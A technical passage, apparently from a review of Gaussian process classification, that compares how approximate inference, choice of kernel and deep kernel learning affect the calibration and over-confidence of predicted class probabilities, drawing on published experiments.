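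In 2008, Nickisch and Rasmussen saw both features in their contour plots of the information score, most clearly for the Sonar data. They describe two ways to reach good predictions. One is to find a good length-scale, around 7, and choose any amplitude above about 20. The other is to start with both parameters at about 7 and lengthen the length-scale to offset any further increase in amplitude. The ridge may be so prominent for Sonar because the data have 60 inputs and they trained on only 108 cases, few enough for a linear boundary to separate most possible labellings.

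### How an approximation distorts the fit

The exact marginal likelihood is as hard to compute as the exact posterior, so each inference method supplies its own estimate. The choice of approximation therefore affects predictions twice, once through the posterior for a given kernel and once through the choice of kernel. Laplace's estimate is

ln p(D) ≈ Σ ln Φ(yᵢmᵢ) − ½ **m**ᵀK⁻¹**m** − ½ ln |I + KW|,

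where **m** is the posterior's peak and W the labels' curvature there. The KL method uses its lower bound, which falls short of the true log marginal likelihood by the divergence that the method minimises.

For one label, the true marginal likelihood is 1/2 at every amplitude, by symmetry. The estimates are:

| σ_f | Exact and EP | KL method | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.496 |
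| 5 | 0.500 | 0.453 | 0.423 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.365 | 0.328 |

These errors add up across labels that do not influence one another. For 100 such labels, Laplace's log marginal likelihood would be too low by 0.8 at σ_f = 1, 17 at σ_f = 5 and 42 at σ_f = 20. The KL method's would be too low by 0.2, 10 and 31 at the same amplitudes. Both methods therefore penalise large amplitudes because the posterior is further from a Gaussian there, not because of anything in the data.

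Correlation between labels makes the errors smaller on real data, but they are still visible. In Kuss and Rasmussen's 2005 contour plots, the highest contours of the log marginal likelihood on the Ionosphere data were −65 for both MCMC and EP and −70 for Laplace. On USPS they were −92 for both MCMC and EP and −100 for Laplace. Laplace's contours on Ionosphere were also slanted compared with EP's, probably because lengthening ℓ as σ_f rises keeps the posterior closer to a Gaussian, which reduces Laplace's error. In the 2008 plots, only EP's estimate levelled off at large amplitudes, as the exact one must.

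After fitting on USPS in the 2005 cross-validation, the latent mean vector had a length of 163 for Laplace and 22,012 for EP, a ratio of 135. These lengths alone can't establish that Laplace chose a far smaller amplitude, because Laplace's peak can fall below the exact mean by a similar factor when the kernel is the same. With a single label and σ_f = 800, the peak is at 4.7 and the exact mean is at 638, a ratio of 137. Better evidence comes from the fixed-kernel experiment on the same digits, for which Kuss and Rasmussen deliberately picked parameters between the values that the two methods had selected.

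EP's length shows that its fitted amplitude on USPS was probably in the hundreds, in at least some of the ten folds. EP still predicted well there, as expected on a plateau.

With Laplace's approximation, predictions fall back towards 0.5 when the kernel's amplitude is large, so a fit that avoids large amplitudes partly protects against this. Nickisch and Rasmussen found that Laplace's estimate of the marginal likelihood agreed well with its own information score. The protection is incomplete. In the scikit-learn example, the fitted kernel had a worse log loss than the initial one.

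Variational bounds are less reliable for choosing the kernel's parameters. The KL method scored best on USPS at settings that did not maximise its bound, and Nickisch and Rasmussen call fitting with this bound problematic. The bound favours amplitudes at which the posterior is nearly Gaussian, so fitting tends to make predictions more cautious, whereas the inference itself makes them slightly over-confident. The two errors may partly cancel. The factorised method's estimate was much worse. With strongly correlated priors, it fell below the value for coin tossing, even though the method often classified the digits correctly.

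Fitting the kernel with a lower bound can give poor parameters even when the Gaussian approximation is good. Some practitioners compute this bound from EP's Gaussian and use it instead of EP's own estimate. Kuss and Rasmussen evaluated the bound on Ionosphere and USPS and found that its contours looked more like Laplace's than EP's. The settings that maximized the bound gave worse predictions than those chosen with EP's own estimate.

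### Separating inference from fitting

These findings suggest fitting the posterior with one objective and the kernel with another. Li, John and Solin (2023) did this in *Improving Hyperparameter Learning under Approximate Inference in Gaussian Process Models*. They fitted the posterior with the variational bound. The variational and EP approximations both equal the prior times one Gaussian factor per label, so they could put the variational factors into EP's formula for the marginal likelihood and choose the kernel parameters that maximised it.

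They also repeated the earlier contour plots with a Matérn kernel, which produces rougher functions than the squared-exponential. On Ionosphere, EP's surface again matched the MCMC surface closely. The variational surface looked clearly different from the MCMC surface, and the hybrid's was much closer to it. Four further data sets, including USPS and Sonar, showed the same pattern.

The gain in prediction was smaller. The comparison used five-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times, on each of 27 data sets with at most 1,000 cases. The hybrid lowered the log loss from 0.160 to 0.141 on the Parkinsons data and from 0.464 to 0.442 on Monks-2, but it made almost no difference on most of the others. Laplace failed most clearly on Acute Nephritis, where its log loss was 0.203, compared with 0.007 for variational inference. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 0.82 and 0.99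 for the correct class, so Laplace was again too cautious on clean labels.

EP's results in this comparison are puzzling because its marginal likelihood surface was accurate, yet its log loss on Ionosphere was 0.230, slightly worse than Laplace's 0.224 and much worse than MCMC's 0.179. Li and colleagues ran EP and Laplace with a different software package and optimiser from the ones they used for the variational methods. EP's optimiser may have stopped at a poor setting instead of finding the surface's peak.

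The hybrid is hard to optimise because its two objectives conflict. The search overshot the optimum in about 54% of cases, so Li and colleagues stop it when the EP-like estimate begins to fall. The hybrid also did worse than ordinary variational inference on four of five data sets when they used sparse models, with 500 inducing inputs for 2,000 to 19,000 cases. On Twonorm, its log loss was 0.524, compared with 0.060 for ordinary variational inference. Only long length-scales work well when there are few inducing inputs, so an estimate of the full model's marginal likelihood is no longer the right target.

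### When the fitted length-scale is too long

Even an exact marginal likelihood can lead to over-confidence. In *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, Hadji and Szábo (2019) studied an idealised form of regression, with no class labels, in which one observes an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 through Gaussian white noise at a level that shrinks as n grows. They examined the coverage of a 95% credible set, which is how often the set contains the true function. The set is a ball around the posterior mean that holds 95% of the posterior's mass.

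Their prior closely resembles a squared-exponential one with the amplitude fixed. It expands the function in a series of increasingly rapid oscillations and gives the i-th coefficient a variance of e^(−i/a)/a, where a acts like an inverse length-scale. Their theorem covers true functions whose i-th squared coefficient lies between m/i^(1+2β) and M/i^(1+2β), for positive constants m, M and β. This is a large and representative class of functions with limited smoothness. They prove that when a is chosen by maximum marginal likelihood, the credible set's coverage tends to zero for every function in the class. Enlarging the set by a factor that grows more slowly than √(log n) does not help.

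The posterior variance of coefficient i, 1/(a e^(i/a) + n), shows how the overconfidence arises. Beyond roughly i = a ln(n/a), the data hardly affect the posterior, which keeps the prior's exponentially small variance. The true coefficients shrink much more slowly, so the posterior gives almost no probability to fine detail that is present but hard to observe. The fitted a is too small; that is, the length-scale is too long. Multiplying the fitted a by log n restores reliable coverage for this class of functions, if the credible set is also enlarged by a constant factor. For extremely smooth functions, whose coefficients also shrink exponentially, the ordinary fit is reliable with that enlargement alone.

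The proof doesn't extend to classification, but Hadji and Szábo also ran a simulation with class labels and a logistic link. At the highest point of the true latent function, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 29% of runs with 100 cases, 16% with 200 and 12% with 500. At two other inputs, coverage was between 85% and 92%. Multiplying the fitted parameter by log n raised coverage at the peak only to 45% with 500 cases, but brought it to 95% at the other two inputs.

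A model can be over-confident about the latent function without giving over-confident class probabilities. With 500 cases the intervals had an average width of 0.35, and the logistic curve has a slope of at most 0.25, so the class probability varies by less than 0.09 across an interval of that width. Coverage also does not measure how far outside the interval the true value lies. At a peak, too long a length-scale flattens the function and presumably pulls the predicted probability towards 0.5, so the model can be too sure of the latent value and too cautious about the label at the same input.

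More recent evidence also comes from outside classification. In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) interpolated a standard test function of two inputs from 150 exact observations and checked the predictions at 1,500 new points. The maximum-likelihood parameters gave accurate predictions but poorly calibrated predictive distributions. Correcting the distributions after fitting improved calibration without reducing accuracy. They also cite a 2023 comparison by Petit and colleagues, in which the choice of kernel family often mattered more than the criterion used to fit its parameters.

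### Averaging over kernel parameters

A point estimate treats the fitted parameters θ as known. A fully Bayesian prediction averages over them as well:

p(y\* = 1 | D) = ∫ p(y\* = 1 | D, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

In the example of ten agreeing labels at one input, suppose that σ_f is equally likely beforehand to be 1, 5 or 20. With the best-fitting value, 20, an eleventh label has a 0.2% chance of being negative. Averaging over all three values, weighted by their marginal likelihoods, raises this to 1.3%, because the smaller values fit the labels less well but still well enough to carry some weight.

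In 1998, Williams and Barber averaged over the kernel's parameters by MCMC, using Laplace's estimate of the marginal likelihood. Averaging gave 3 errors on 120 test crabs and 68 on 332 Pima cases, compared with 4 and 69 for a point estimate fitted with a penalty. Sampling took several hours per task, while the point estimates took two minutes or less. They did not report log loss, and error counts could hardly show whether averaging improved the predicted probabilities.

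Filippone and Girolami (2013), in *Pseudo-Marginal Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Processes*, removed the approximation from this procedure. They drew 64 samples from EP's Gaussian at each proposed θ and reweighted them to get an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood. MCMC with these estimates still converges to the exact posterior over θ. On five data sets, with 40 training sets of each size, averaging over θ generally gave better results than a point estimate fitted with EP.

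Their scores, however, measure how accuracy and ranking improve as the classifier abstains on its least confident cases, so they depend mainly on the order of the predictions. Moving every probability halfway towards 0.5 would preserve that order and barely change the scores, but could make calibration much worse. The experiment therefore shows that averaging helps identify which cases the classifier should be unsure about, but not that it makes the stated probabilities more accurate.

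Li and colleagues measured log loss directly. Their MCMC runs sampled both the latent values and the kernel parameters, so comparing them with the hybrid point estimate does not separate the effect of exact inference from that of averaging over kernel parameters. To three decimals, MCMC's mean log loss was lower than the hybrid's on 5 of the 27 data sets, equal on 11 and higher on 11. The difference never exceeded 0.015 except on Balloons, which has only 16 cases. According to the table's caption, MCMC had the best result on every data set except Balloons, but these means do not support that claim.

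The small effect is plausible for a kernel with only two parameters. A few hundred labels either determine the amplitude and length-scale fairly well or leave them uncertain along the ridge and the plateau, where different settings give similar predictions.

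## What changes when the kernel is richer or several kernels are combined?

Whatever values of σ_f and ℓ are fitted, the squared-exponential kernel favours smooth functions, and a label has almost no effect on predictions more than a few length-scales away. Other kernels can let a label affect predictions much further away, so they can give confident predictions where the squared-exponential kernel gives probabilities near 0.5. Changing the kernel usually changes the prior variance too, which makes kernels harder to compare.

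### The building blocks

In these formulas, d is the distance |x − x′|.

- **Constant**, σ_c². The latent function has the same unknown value everywhere, so every input gets the same probability. With σ_c = 1 this is the (s + 1)/(n + 2) rule met earlier as the limit of a long length-scale.
- **Linear**, σ_w² x·x′. The latent function is a straight line (or a plane) through the origin with an unknown slope. Adding a constant kernel frees it from the origin and gives Bayesian probit regression.
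- **Polynomial**, (c + x·x′)^p. The latent function is a polynomial of degree p.
- **Matérn**. This family has a parameter ν for smoothness. At ν = 1/2 the kernel is σ_f² exp(−d/ℓ), and its functions are continuous but jagged. Larger values give smoother functions, and the squared-exponential kernel is the limit as ν grows.
- **Rational quadratic**, σ_f² (1 + d²/(2αℓ²))^(−α). This is an average of squared-exponential kernels with different length-scales, so the function can vary quickly and slowly at once.
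- **Periodic**, σ_f² exp(−2 sin²(πd/λ)/ℓ²). The function repeats exactly with period λ.
- **Neural-network or arcsine kernel**, (2/π) arcsin[2x̃·x̃′ / √((1 + 2x̃·x̃)(1 + 2x̃′·x̃′))], with x̃ = (1, x). This is the covariance of a network with random weights and one infinitely wide hidden layer of S-shaped units. Its functions level off far from the origin.

The spectral mixture kernel, which Wilson and Adams introduced in 2013, describes a function by its frequencies. As *Scalable Lévy Process Priors for Spectral Kernel Learning* (2018) explains, the squared-exponential kernel corresponds to a single Gaussian centred at frequency zero. The spectral mixture kernel uses several Gaussians at any frequencies, which for one input gives

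k(x, x′) = Σ w_q exp(−2π²v_q d²) cos(2πμ_q d).

The cosine allows negative correlations. If one component with σ_f = 1 dominates and decays slowly, a positive label lowers the predicted probability of the positive class half a period away to about 1/3. A squared-exponential kernel can't produce this effect because its correlations are never negative.

Any of these kernels that depend on distance can have a separate length-scale for each input dimension. The exponent of the squared-exponential kernel then becomes −Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²/(2ℓᵢ²). In the earlier example with one relevant input and five irrelevant ones, a positive label raised the probability of a matching case only to 0.502 when all inputs shared a length-scale of 0.3. If the five irrelevant inputs have length-scales of 5 instead, the same label raises it to 0.664.

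### Sums and products

If two independent latent functions have kernels k₁ and k₂, their sum has the kernel k₁ + k₂. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if they are similar under either k₁ or k₂, but similar under the product k₁k₂ only if they are similar under both. *The Automatic Statistician for Classification* (He, 2016) compares the sum to a logical OR and the product to a logical AND.

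A squared-exponential kernel on several inputs is a product with one factor per input. Suppose two cases agree on one input but lie three length-scales apart on the other, and the total prior variance is 1. A positive label on one case then raises the other's probability of a positive label to 0.502 under the product kernel, and to 0.581 under a sum of two one-input kernels, each with variance 1/2.

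Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, built a kernel that includes every order of interaction between the inputs. The first-order part is a sum of one-input kernels, the second-order part is a sum of products over all pairs of inputs, and so on. Each order has its own variance parameter. They tested the model on a synthetic regression problem in which the function was the sum of two sine waves, one per input, and the training data came from an L-shaped region. The model correctly predicted a peak far from all the training data.

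Products can also restrict a pattern to one region. *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (2013) notes that multiplying a kernel by a squared-exponential kernel turns global structure into local structure. For example, a periodic function then keeps the same repeating pattern only over a limited distance.

### Far from the data

The one-label formula derived earlier, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, holds for every kernel. The table applies it to a positive label at x = 1. All length-scales are 1, and each individual kernel has a prior variance of 1 at x = 1. Each sum combines two of these kernels, so its prior variance there is 2.

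| Kernel | Probability at x = 1 | At x = 10 | As x → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Rational quadratic, α = 1 | 0.667 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| Constant | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Periodic, λ = 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | repeats |
| Linear | 0.667 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| Quadratic, (1 + xx′)²/4 | 0.667 | 0.639 | 0.615 |
| Arcsine, rescaled | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
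| Squared-exponential + constant | 0.732 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| Squared-exponential + linear | 0.732 | 0.694 | 0.696 |
| Squared-exponential × linear | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The first three kernels have the form σ_f² g(d/ℓ), analysed by Nickisch and Rasmussen, where g falls steadily from 1 to 0. With any such kernel, the probability returns to 0.5 far from the data, as it does with the squared-exponential. The choice among these kernels affects only how quickly this happens.

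With a constant added, the distant latent value is the constant plus a squared-exponential part about which the data say nothing. If the constant has posterior mean m_c and variance s_c², the probability tends to

Φ(m_c / √(1 + σ_f² + s_c²)).

When the training inputs cover many length-scales, the data determine the constant well, and this limit is close to the overall frequency of the positive class. For a frequency of 80% and σ_f = 1, the constant is about 1.19, since Φ(1.19/√2) = 0.80. When the inputs cover only a few length-scales, the data can't separate the constant from the rest of the function, and the limit lies between 0.5 and the class frequency. Returning to the class frequency improves calibration if distant cases resemble the average training case. This would not have helped in the experiments of Grefsrud and colleagues, where one class dominated the tails.

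A linear kernel behaves differently because its latent mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to x. If the slope has posterior mean m_w and standard deviation s_w, then

p(y = 1 | x) ≈ Φ(m_w x / √(1 + s_w² x²)) → Φ(m_w / s_w) as x → ∞.

In the other direction the limit is one minus this value. Far from the origin only the sign of the slope matters, so the exact limit as x increases is the posterior probability that the slope is positive. For one label at x = 1 this probability is 3/4, and the Gaussian formula gives 0.753. Adding a squared-exponential kernel adds a bounded variance, which is negligible at large x. The limit still changes, from 0.750 to 0.696 in the table, because the squared-exponential part accounts for some of the label and leaves the slope less certain.

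Classifiers built on networks of rectified linear units (ReLU) have a similar limit because their outputs are linear far enough from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) puts a Gaussian over the network's weights and shows that adjusting it can bring confidence far from the data closer to one half, though not necessarily all the way. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) point out in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that finitely many ReLU features give a variance that grows with the square of the distance, which can leave the model overconfident even arbitrarily far away. Infinitely many features give a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance.

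A one-input example shows why cubic growth in the latent variance is enough to keep the classifier from staying confident far from the data. Summing hinge functions max(0, x − c), with hinges c spread evenly over the positive numbers, gives a kernel proportional to x²x′/2 − x³/6 for x ≤ x′. Beyond the data, the latent mean is a straight line, but the standard deviation grows like x^1.5 and eventually overtakes it. With the same single label and a prior variance of 1 at x = 1, the predicted probability is 0.605 at x = 10 and 0.511 at x = 1,000. Adding such a kernel to a linear one therefore lets the classifier extend a trend for some distance without staying confident indefinitely.

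### When extrapolation makes the classifier over-confident

The limit Φ(m_w/s_w) depends on how precisely the data determine the slope, not on how steep it is. Suppose the slope has a posterior mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which would take roughly 650 labels on an input with unit variance. With this weak but precisely estimated slope, the model predicts 0.58 at x = 1, 0.96 at x = 10 and 0.99997 in the limit.

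Whether this is over-confident depends on the true function. If the trend continues, the true probability at x = 10 is 0.98, and the expected log loss is 0.11, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5. But if the trend levels off at x = 3, the true probability at x = 10 is 0.73, and the expected log loss is 0.93, which is worse than for a forecast of 0.5. Training labels at x between −2 and 2 can't distinguish these cases, because the two functions are identical there.

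The arbitrariness is easier to see with polynomial kernels. Given the single positive label at x = 1, the predicted probability at x = −10 is 0.25 with the linear kernel and 0.59 with the quadratic kernel.

Additive kernels extrapolate too, to new combinations of inputs. A first-order additive function of two inputs satisfies

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)

exactly. Suppose that many labels have established a latent value of 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at each of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model then infers a latent value of 2 at (1, 1), a probability of 0.98, with practically no uncertainty and without having seen a case there. If the two inputs interact, this can be badly wrong. A product of squared-exponential kernels with these points three length-scales apart would give 0.51.

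Giving the interaction a share of the prior variance can reduce this risk, as can multiplying the linear kernel by a squared-exponential one. The last row of the table shows that the product removes the extrapolation entirely, so any benefit from it is lost too.

### Added variance as a confound

In the table, adding a linear kernel to the squared-exponential raises the probability at the labelled input, x = 1, from 0.667 to 0.732. The increase comes from the prior variance there, which rises from 1 to 2, and not from linearity. Doubling the variance of the squared-exponential kernel alone also gives 0.732. At x = 10, however, the doubled squared-exponential still gives 0.500.

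To isolate the effect of the kernel's shape, we can halve both parts of the sum so that the prior variance at x = 1 is 1 again. The sum then gives 0.667 at x = 1, the same as the squared-exponential kernel, and 0.664 at x = 10. The remaining difference between the kernels comes entirely from the sum's ability to extrapolate. The prior variances match only at x = 1, because the linear kernel's variance grows with x. On real data, we would match the average prior variance over the training inputs.

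The confound can be large in kernels with many terms. With ten inputs and a variance of 1 for every term, the full additive kernel has 1,023 terms and so a prior variance of 1,023. One label then gives a probability of 0.986 at its own input, compared with 0.667 for a unit-variance squared-exponential kernel. A reader might attribute this difference to the interactions, when it comes only from the larger amplitude.

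*Scalable Gaussian Process Classification with Additive Noise for Various Likelihoods* (2019) reports a comparison on 19 benchmark data sets in which the methods used different kernels. For data with d input variables, an earlier method had used the sum of a Matérn kernel with length-scale 0.1√d and a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale √d, each with variance 5, for a total variance of 10. Other methods used only a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 0.1√d and variance 5. With these settings, a single label gives its class a predicted probability of 0.863 at its own input under the summed kernel and 0.814 under the single kernel.

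The length-scales also differ. If the inputs are standardised, two random cases are typically √(2d) apart, which is 14 times the shorter length-scale. At that distance, one case's label raises the other's predicted probability to 0.553 under the summed kernel but leaves it at 0.500 under the single kernel. A difference in performance could therefore come from the variance, the longer length-scale or the rougher Matérn component. The 2019 paper also includes runs of its own classifiers with the summed kernel, to allow a like-for-like comparison with the earlier method.

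The other way to make a comparison fair is to refit every kernel by maximum marginal likelihood. This is more practical because it shows what a user would get from each kernel after an ordinary fit, but it doesn't separate the effects of kernel shape and amplitude. Changing the parameters alone can change confidence considerably, as in the scikit-learn example.

### Additive kernels on real class labels

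In 2011, Duvenaud and colleagues refitted each kernel in this way when they compared three kernels on six binary data sets. They used EP for inference, a fitted constant mean and ten train-test splits. The kernels were a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale per input, a first-order additive kernel, and the full additive kernel with interactions up to order ten. The log losses are in natural units.

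| Data set | Error (%), squared-exponential / first-order / full additive | Log loss, squared-exponential / first-order / full additive |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.7 / 5.2 / 5.6 | 0.146 / 0.163 / 0.150 |
| Pima diabetes | 23.7 / 22.4 / 23.1 | 0.478 / 0.461 / 0.466 |
| Sonar | 16.4 / 15.8 / 15.7 | 0.425 / 0.377 / 0.409 |
| Ionosphere | 6.8 / 8.5 / 8.0 | 0.236 / 0.312 / 0.295 |
| Liver | 31.2 / 29.8 / 30.1 | 0.601 / 0.569 / 0.588 |
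| Heart | 20.6 / 16.8 / 18.5 | 0.480 / 0.393 / 0.415 |

The first-order kernel had the lowest log loss on four data sets and the squared-exponential on the other two. Switching from the squared-exponential to the first-order kernel raised the geometric mean probability of the correct class from 0.62 to 0.68 on Heart, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.73 on Ionosphere. The full additive kernel includes both kernels as special cases, yet its log loss fell between theirs on every data set.

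When the first-order kernel replaced the squared-exponential, log loss and error moved in the same direction on all six data sets, so better or worse classification may account for much of the difference in log loss. Duvenaud and colleagues did not report the ECE or a reliability diagram. On Ionosphere, the first-order kernel had an error rate of 8.5% and a log loss of 0.312. A calibrated classifier with that error rate would have a log loss of at most 0.29. The gap may be a sign of miscalibration, but it could also arise by chance in a data set of 351 cases, and it doesn't show whether the probabilities were too cautious or too confident.

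The same table shows a linear model that was clearly over-confident. On Sonar, logistic regression had an error rate of 27% but a log loss of 4.609, far above the 0.693 of a constant forecast of 0.5. With 60 inputs and only 208 cases, a plane can separate most of the training labels, and fitting without a penalty then makes the slopes extremely large. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel puts a prior on the slopes and averages over them, which should prevent losses this large.

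Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, repeated the comparison with five-fold cross-validation and found no significant differences in performance between the kernels. In the 2011 fits, sixth-order interactions accounted for 96% of the variance on Pima, but they show that such a split is not unique. One can add a constant to one component and subtract it from another without changing any prediction, and high-order terms can absorb low-order effects. The kernel Lu and colleagues propose forces each component to average zero over its inputs, and it performed as well with only a few low-order terms. The uncertainty of a single component in an unconstrained sum is therefore a poor guide to the uncertainty of the prediction.

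Their larger comparison covers 29 classification data sets. The constrained additive kernel averaged 87.2% accuracy and a log loss of 0.267, compared with 85.9% and 0.291 for a standard sparse variational classifier, whose kernel is not given in the results. The additive kernel had a lower log loss on 16 data sets and a higher one on 13. Its largest gain was on Monks-1, an artificial logic problem, where log loss fell from 0.307 to 0.027 and accuracy rose from 82.5% to 98.8%. On Fertility, which has 100 cases, log loss rose from 0.296 to 0.380.

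These averages may overstate the benefit of the additive kernel. One data set, listed as "conn-bench", has the same 208 cases as Sonar but 61 inputs instead of 60. The sparse classifier was right on 97.6% of its test cases, and an ensemble of decision trees was right on all of them, although Gaussian process classifiers normally misclassify about 15% of Sonar. The extra input probably reveals the class, as a row number would in a file sorted by class. An additive kernel can easily isolate such an input, so some of its gains may come from this flaw. The additive model also had transformed inputs and a prior on its variances, so the kernel was not the only difference.

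For the large SUSY physics data set, Lu and colleagues report only the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases but not how well its probabilities are calibrated. This area rose from 0.852 with a squared-exponential kernel to 0.865 with their own kernel.

### Separate length-scales in practice

In a rough comparison on three data sets, separate length-scales did not lower log loss, although the calculation with five irrelevant inputs suggests they should help a great deal. Kuss and Rasmussen used EP with one shared length-scale in 2005, and converting their information scores with the class frequencies gives log losses of about 0.47 on Pima, 0.32 on Sonar and 0.19 on Ionosphere. The 2011 results with a length-scale per input were 0.478, 0.425 and 0.236.

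The richer kernel did no better on Pima, which has 8 inputs, and did worse on the two data sets with more than 30. This is weak evidence because the two studies used different splits and preprocessing. But overfitting would explain the pattern, since 60 length-scales are too many to learn reliably from about 200 binary labels. A model that gives an irrelevant input a short length-scale will treat new cases as far from the training data and push their probabilities towards 0.5, while one that wrongly ignores a relevant input may become too confident.

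### Searching for a kernel

Compositional kernel search (2013) builds a kernel automatically by starting with simple one-input kernels and repeatedly adding or multiplying in others. *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician* (2017) lists the base kernels as squared-exponential, linear and periodic, and notes that one can read the result as a sum of separate functions. This work and the spectral mixture kernel were developed for regression, so their results don't show how either affects class probabilities.

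He applied the search to classification in 2016, using only squared-exponential base kernels in the reported tests. The program fitted each candidate's parameters by marginal likelihood, then chose among candidates by cross-validated error. On Pima it selected a function of glucose level plus an interaction between family history and age. The error was 21.8%, compared with 24.5% for the best single input. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data the error fell from 7.6% to 2.6%.

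He reports error rates and marginal likelihoods but no log loss, Brier score or ECE. The error rates are probably somewhat too low, because the search selected kernels by the same measure. That measure also ignores how confident the predictions are.

The search sometimes returned models with such a short length-scale that they treated neighbouring training points as independent. Requiring each length-scale to be at least the smallest gap between distinct values of the input and at most twice the input's range prevented this. This precaution is useful with any flexible kernel, particularly when inputs take only a few distinct values.

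### A comparison from 2026 that measures calibration

Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared the expected calibration error (ECE) of a squared-exponential kernel, a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 and a power-exponential kernel, which replaces the squared difference in each input with |xᵢ − xᵢ′|^p for a fitted p between 1 and 2. They refitted each kernel's parameters and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

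The kernels ranked differently on different data. On a binary task on electrical grid stability, with 11 inputs and at least 200 training cases, the Matérn kernel had the lowest accuracy and the worst ECE of the three. On a seven-class task on steel plate faults, with 26 inputs and up to 200 training cases, the Matérn kernel had the best ECE and, by a small margin, the best accuracy. Johnson and colleagues present these results in plots, so the ranking of the kernels is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

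The marginal likelihood did not predict this reversal. The Matérn kernel had the worst marginal likelihood on all four of their classification data sets, including the steel plates, where it was best calibrated. But in their regression experiments, choosing the model with the best training likelihood gave the best test performance or close to it. They advise against using the marginal likelihood as the only criterion for choosing a kernel in classification.

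Part of the discrepancy may come from their method of inference. They turned class labels into continuous targets and fitted a regression model to them, so their marginal likelihood measures how well the kernel predicts the transformed targets, not the labels themselves. The transformation has its own setting for how far to trust each label. In an example with 14 training points, raising this setting from 0.01 to 0.1 moved the probabilities towards intermediate values without a change in the type of kernel. Johnson and colleagues say it remains unclear how much of the classification error comes from the transformation. Nickisch and Rasmussen's 96 trials don't resolve this either, because they compared inference methods, not kernels.

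## Do kernels learned by neural networks make the classifier over-confident?

They often do, although the network alone is usually more over-confident still, and one recent method is partly too cautious. The kernels described so far compare inputs directly, which works badly for images, where two pictures of the same digit can differ in most of their pixels. A deep kernel passes each input through a neural network g and applies an ordinary kernel to the outputs, called features:

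k_deep(x, x′) = k(g(x), g(x′)).

Deep kernel learning treats the network's weights as kernel parameters and fits them together with σ_f and ℓ, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood or a lower bound on it. The network can reduce thousands of pixels to a few dozen features, which makes a test case more likely to have labelled neighbours, so the predicted probabilities can be closer to 0 or 1. But the network can also make predictions confident far from the data, where an ordinary kernel would give cautious ones.

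### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

With σ_f = 5, a classifier trained on one positive label predicts a probability of 0.911 at the labelled input. With a squared-exponential kernel on the raw inputs, it predicts 0.500 at an input ten length-scales away. If a network maps both inputs to the same features, the prediction at the distant input is also 0.911. If the network only shrinks the distance tenfold, to one length-scale, the prediction is 0.698. When the features are equal, more labels can't make the two predictions differ, because both inputs have equal covariances with each training case and so the same latent mean and variance.

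Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, describe a version of this called feature collapse, in which the network maps all the data onto a low-dimensional surface. The network is meant to compress the data somewhat, since all handwritten threes should have similar features. But nothing in the training data prevents it from mapping a picture of something it wasn't trained on close to the threes.

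In *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes*, Tran, Bonilla and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on handwritten digits and showed them pictures of the letters A to J. GPDNN, a hybrid of a convolutional network and a Gaussian process, was very uncertain about the letters when the network was shallow, but nearly certain about a large fraction of them when the network was deeper. Feature collapse would produce this result, though Tran and colleagues didn't examine the features.

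### Fitting thousands of kernel parameters

Fitting the network by marginal likelihood can produce over-confidence even on familiar kinds of input. Suppose 100 training labels are coin tosses, 50 of each class, and the network is flexible enough to map all the positive cases to one point and all the negative cases to another, many length-scales away. With σ_f = 1, the marginal likelihood of 50 agreeing labels at one point is 1/51, so the log marginal likelihood of all 100 labels is −2 ln 51, or −7.9. This is much higher than the −69.3 obtained by giving each label a probability of 1/2.

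Measured against Nickisch and Rasmussen's baseline, this kernel appears to capture a great deal of structure in pure noise. But the baseline assumes that the kernel was chosen without looking at the labels, an assumption that fitting thousands of parameters can violate, though fitting two hardly does. A new case that lands on either point gets a probability of 51/52, or 0.98, for one class but belongs to that class only half the time, so the expected log loss is 1.99, compared with 0.69 for a constant forecast of 0.5.

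Ober and colleagues found similar overfitting in regression. They fitted 200 points with one input variable, using a squared-exponential kernel on the two outputs of a network with about 5,000 weights. The fit was jagged and extrapolated wildly, and it was worse than the fit from the same network trained on squared error alone. The fitted kernel gave almost every pair of inputs a correlation near 1, and runs that ended with lower correlations had a lower marginal likelihood.

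Their explanation is now in dispute. For regression with n measured values **y**, write the covariance of the measurements as σ_f²M. The log marginal likelihood is then, up to a constant,

−(n/2) ln σ_f² − ½ ln |M| − **y**ᵀM⁻¹**y** / (2σ_f²).

The best amplitude satisfies σ_f² = **y**ᵀM⁻¹**y**/n, which makes the last term −n/2 for every kernel. Ober and colleagues conclude that a flexible kernel can gain mainly by shrinking the determinant |M|, and that correlating all the training points does this. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, answer that the best amplitude itself depends on the kernel. Substituting it leaves

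−(n/2) ln(**y**ᵀM⁻¹**y**/n) − ½ ln |M|,

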